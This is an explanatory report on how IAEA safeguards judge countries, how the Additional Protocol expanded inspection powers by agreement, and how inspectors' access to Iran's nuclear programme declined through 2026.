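
### Judging a country as a whole

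The IAEA used to apply the same inspection rules to each type of facility in every country. Much of its effort therefore went to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Canada and Japan, even where it had little reason for suspicion. It gradually moved to a "state-level" approach, in which analysts study a country as a whole, work out the routes by which it could make material for a bomb, and plan inspections to cover them. The latest edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) notes a growing emphasis on state-level considerations, and Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the approach as the most recent of four stages in the system's history.

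The analysts use the country's declarations, inspection results, satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments. A country that cooperates well can receive fewer routine inspections, so the approach can reduce intrusion as well as increase it.

From about 2012, Russia led objections to the approach, with support from countries including Argentina, Brazil and Iran. They made three main complaints:

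- Analysts might treat similar countries differently for political reasons.
- Intelligence from rival governments might be biased or false.
- IAEA staff had developed the approach without clear approval from member governments.

The worry about intelligence had some basis. In 2003 the agency found that documents the United States had given it about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged. But outside information has also led inspectors to evidence. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in Tehran as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium. A sensible rule would let the agency use intelligence in deciding where to look but require physical evidence before it accuses anyone.

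In 2014 the IAEA responded with a long document in which it promised to use objective factors and said the approach created no new legal obligations. The document answered the legal complaint better than the political one, because analysts still have to judge which routes to a bomb are plausible.

### Expansion by agreement

The Additional Protocol is a good model for expanding a monitor's powers. The old limits had demonstrably failed, and the agency separated the powers it already had from those it needed to request. Governments then negotiated the new powers openly and wrote them down, and each country could decide whether to accept them. The inspections kept their original purpose. Inspectors can now visit a factory that makes centrifuge parts, but they are still looking for nuclear weapons work, not evidence of unrelated offenses such as tax evasion.

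States have not always been entirely free to decide whether to adopt the protocol. Australia makes it a condition for selling uranium to countries without nuclear weapons, and the Security Council has told Iran to apply it. It is also harder to argue that states consented to the state-level approach, since staff developed much of it before governments had agreed on what it meant.

Because the protocol is voluntary, countries of concern can stay out. The IAEA counted 136 countries with the protocol in force around 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria were among those without it. Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept inspections only of particular items.

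According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA could conclude for 2021 that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. It was still checking for undeclared activities in 60 others. Another 45 had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol in force, and there the agency could confirm only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

### What inspectors can see in Iran

Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016, under a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal.

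| Period | Declared nuclear material | Undeclared places at short notice | Workshops that make centrifuge parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to February 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Yes | No | Only recordings that Iran kept |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Only at sites the strikes had not damaged | No | No |
| Late 2026 | Only at the Bushehr power plant | No | No |

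The visits to undeclared places had been especially useful. Under the protocol, inspectors found traces of uranium at several sites Iran had not declared. The IAEA's board eventually reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with the resulting investigation, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

Access to the centrifuge workshops came from the 2015 deal, not the protocol. Centrifuges enrich uranium, so counting their parts helps show whether a country could be equipping a secret plant. Iran agreed in September 2021 to prolong some of this monitoring but removed many of the cameras in June 2022. After that, the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had built.

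Counting declared material kept working until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and Iran suspended cooperation. By then the agency had recorded about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one within a month. By November 2026, inspectors had not seen the material for 17 months.

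Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites later in 2025 (IAEA, 2025). They stopped all work in Iran in February 2026 because of a new war, and resumed in June with a visit to Bushehr (IAEA, 2026). A preliminary agreement that month to end the war raised hopes of wider inspections, but Bushehr was still the only site inspectors visited in the quarter before the board's November meeting, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The Bushehr reactor, which uses fuel supplied by Russia, is much less worrying than the enrichment plants.

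The agency knows even less about a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where satellites can photograph only the entrances.

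According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran blames the attacks for its failure to comply and says it suspended cooperation partly because the IAEA did not condemn them. The attacks help explain the loss of access, but the board had already found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, the day before they began. Iran also says safe access to the damaged sites is impossible, but the four Western governments that sponsored the board's resolution say the IAEA knows of no technical obstacle. A government that fears another attack may be reluctant to reveal where its uranium is, even though its safeguards agreement requires it to.

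The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on September 9, 2026, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either could veto any action by the council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described a response as unlikely. Iran's president said later that month that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, but the talks had stalled.
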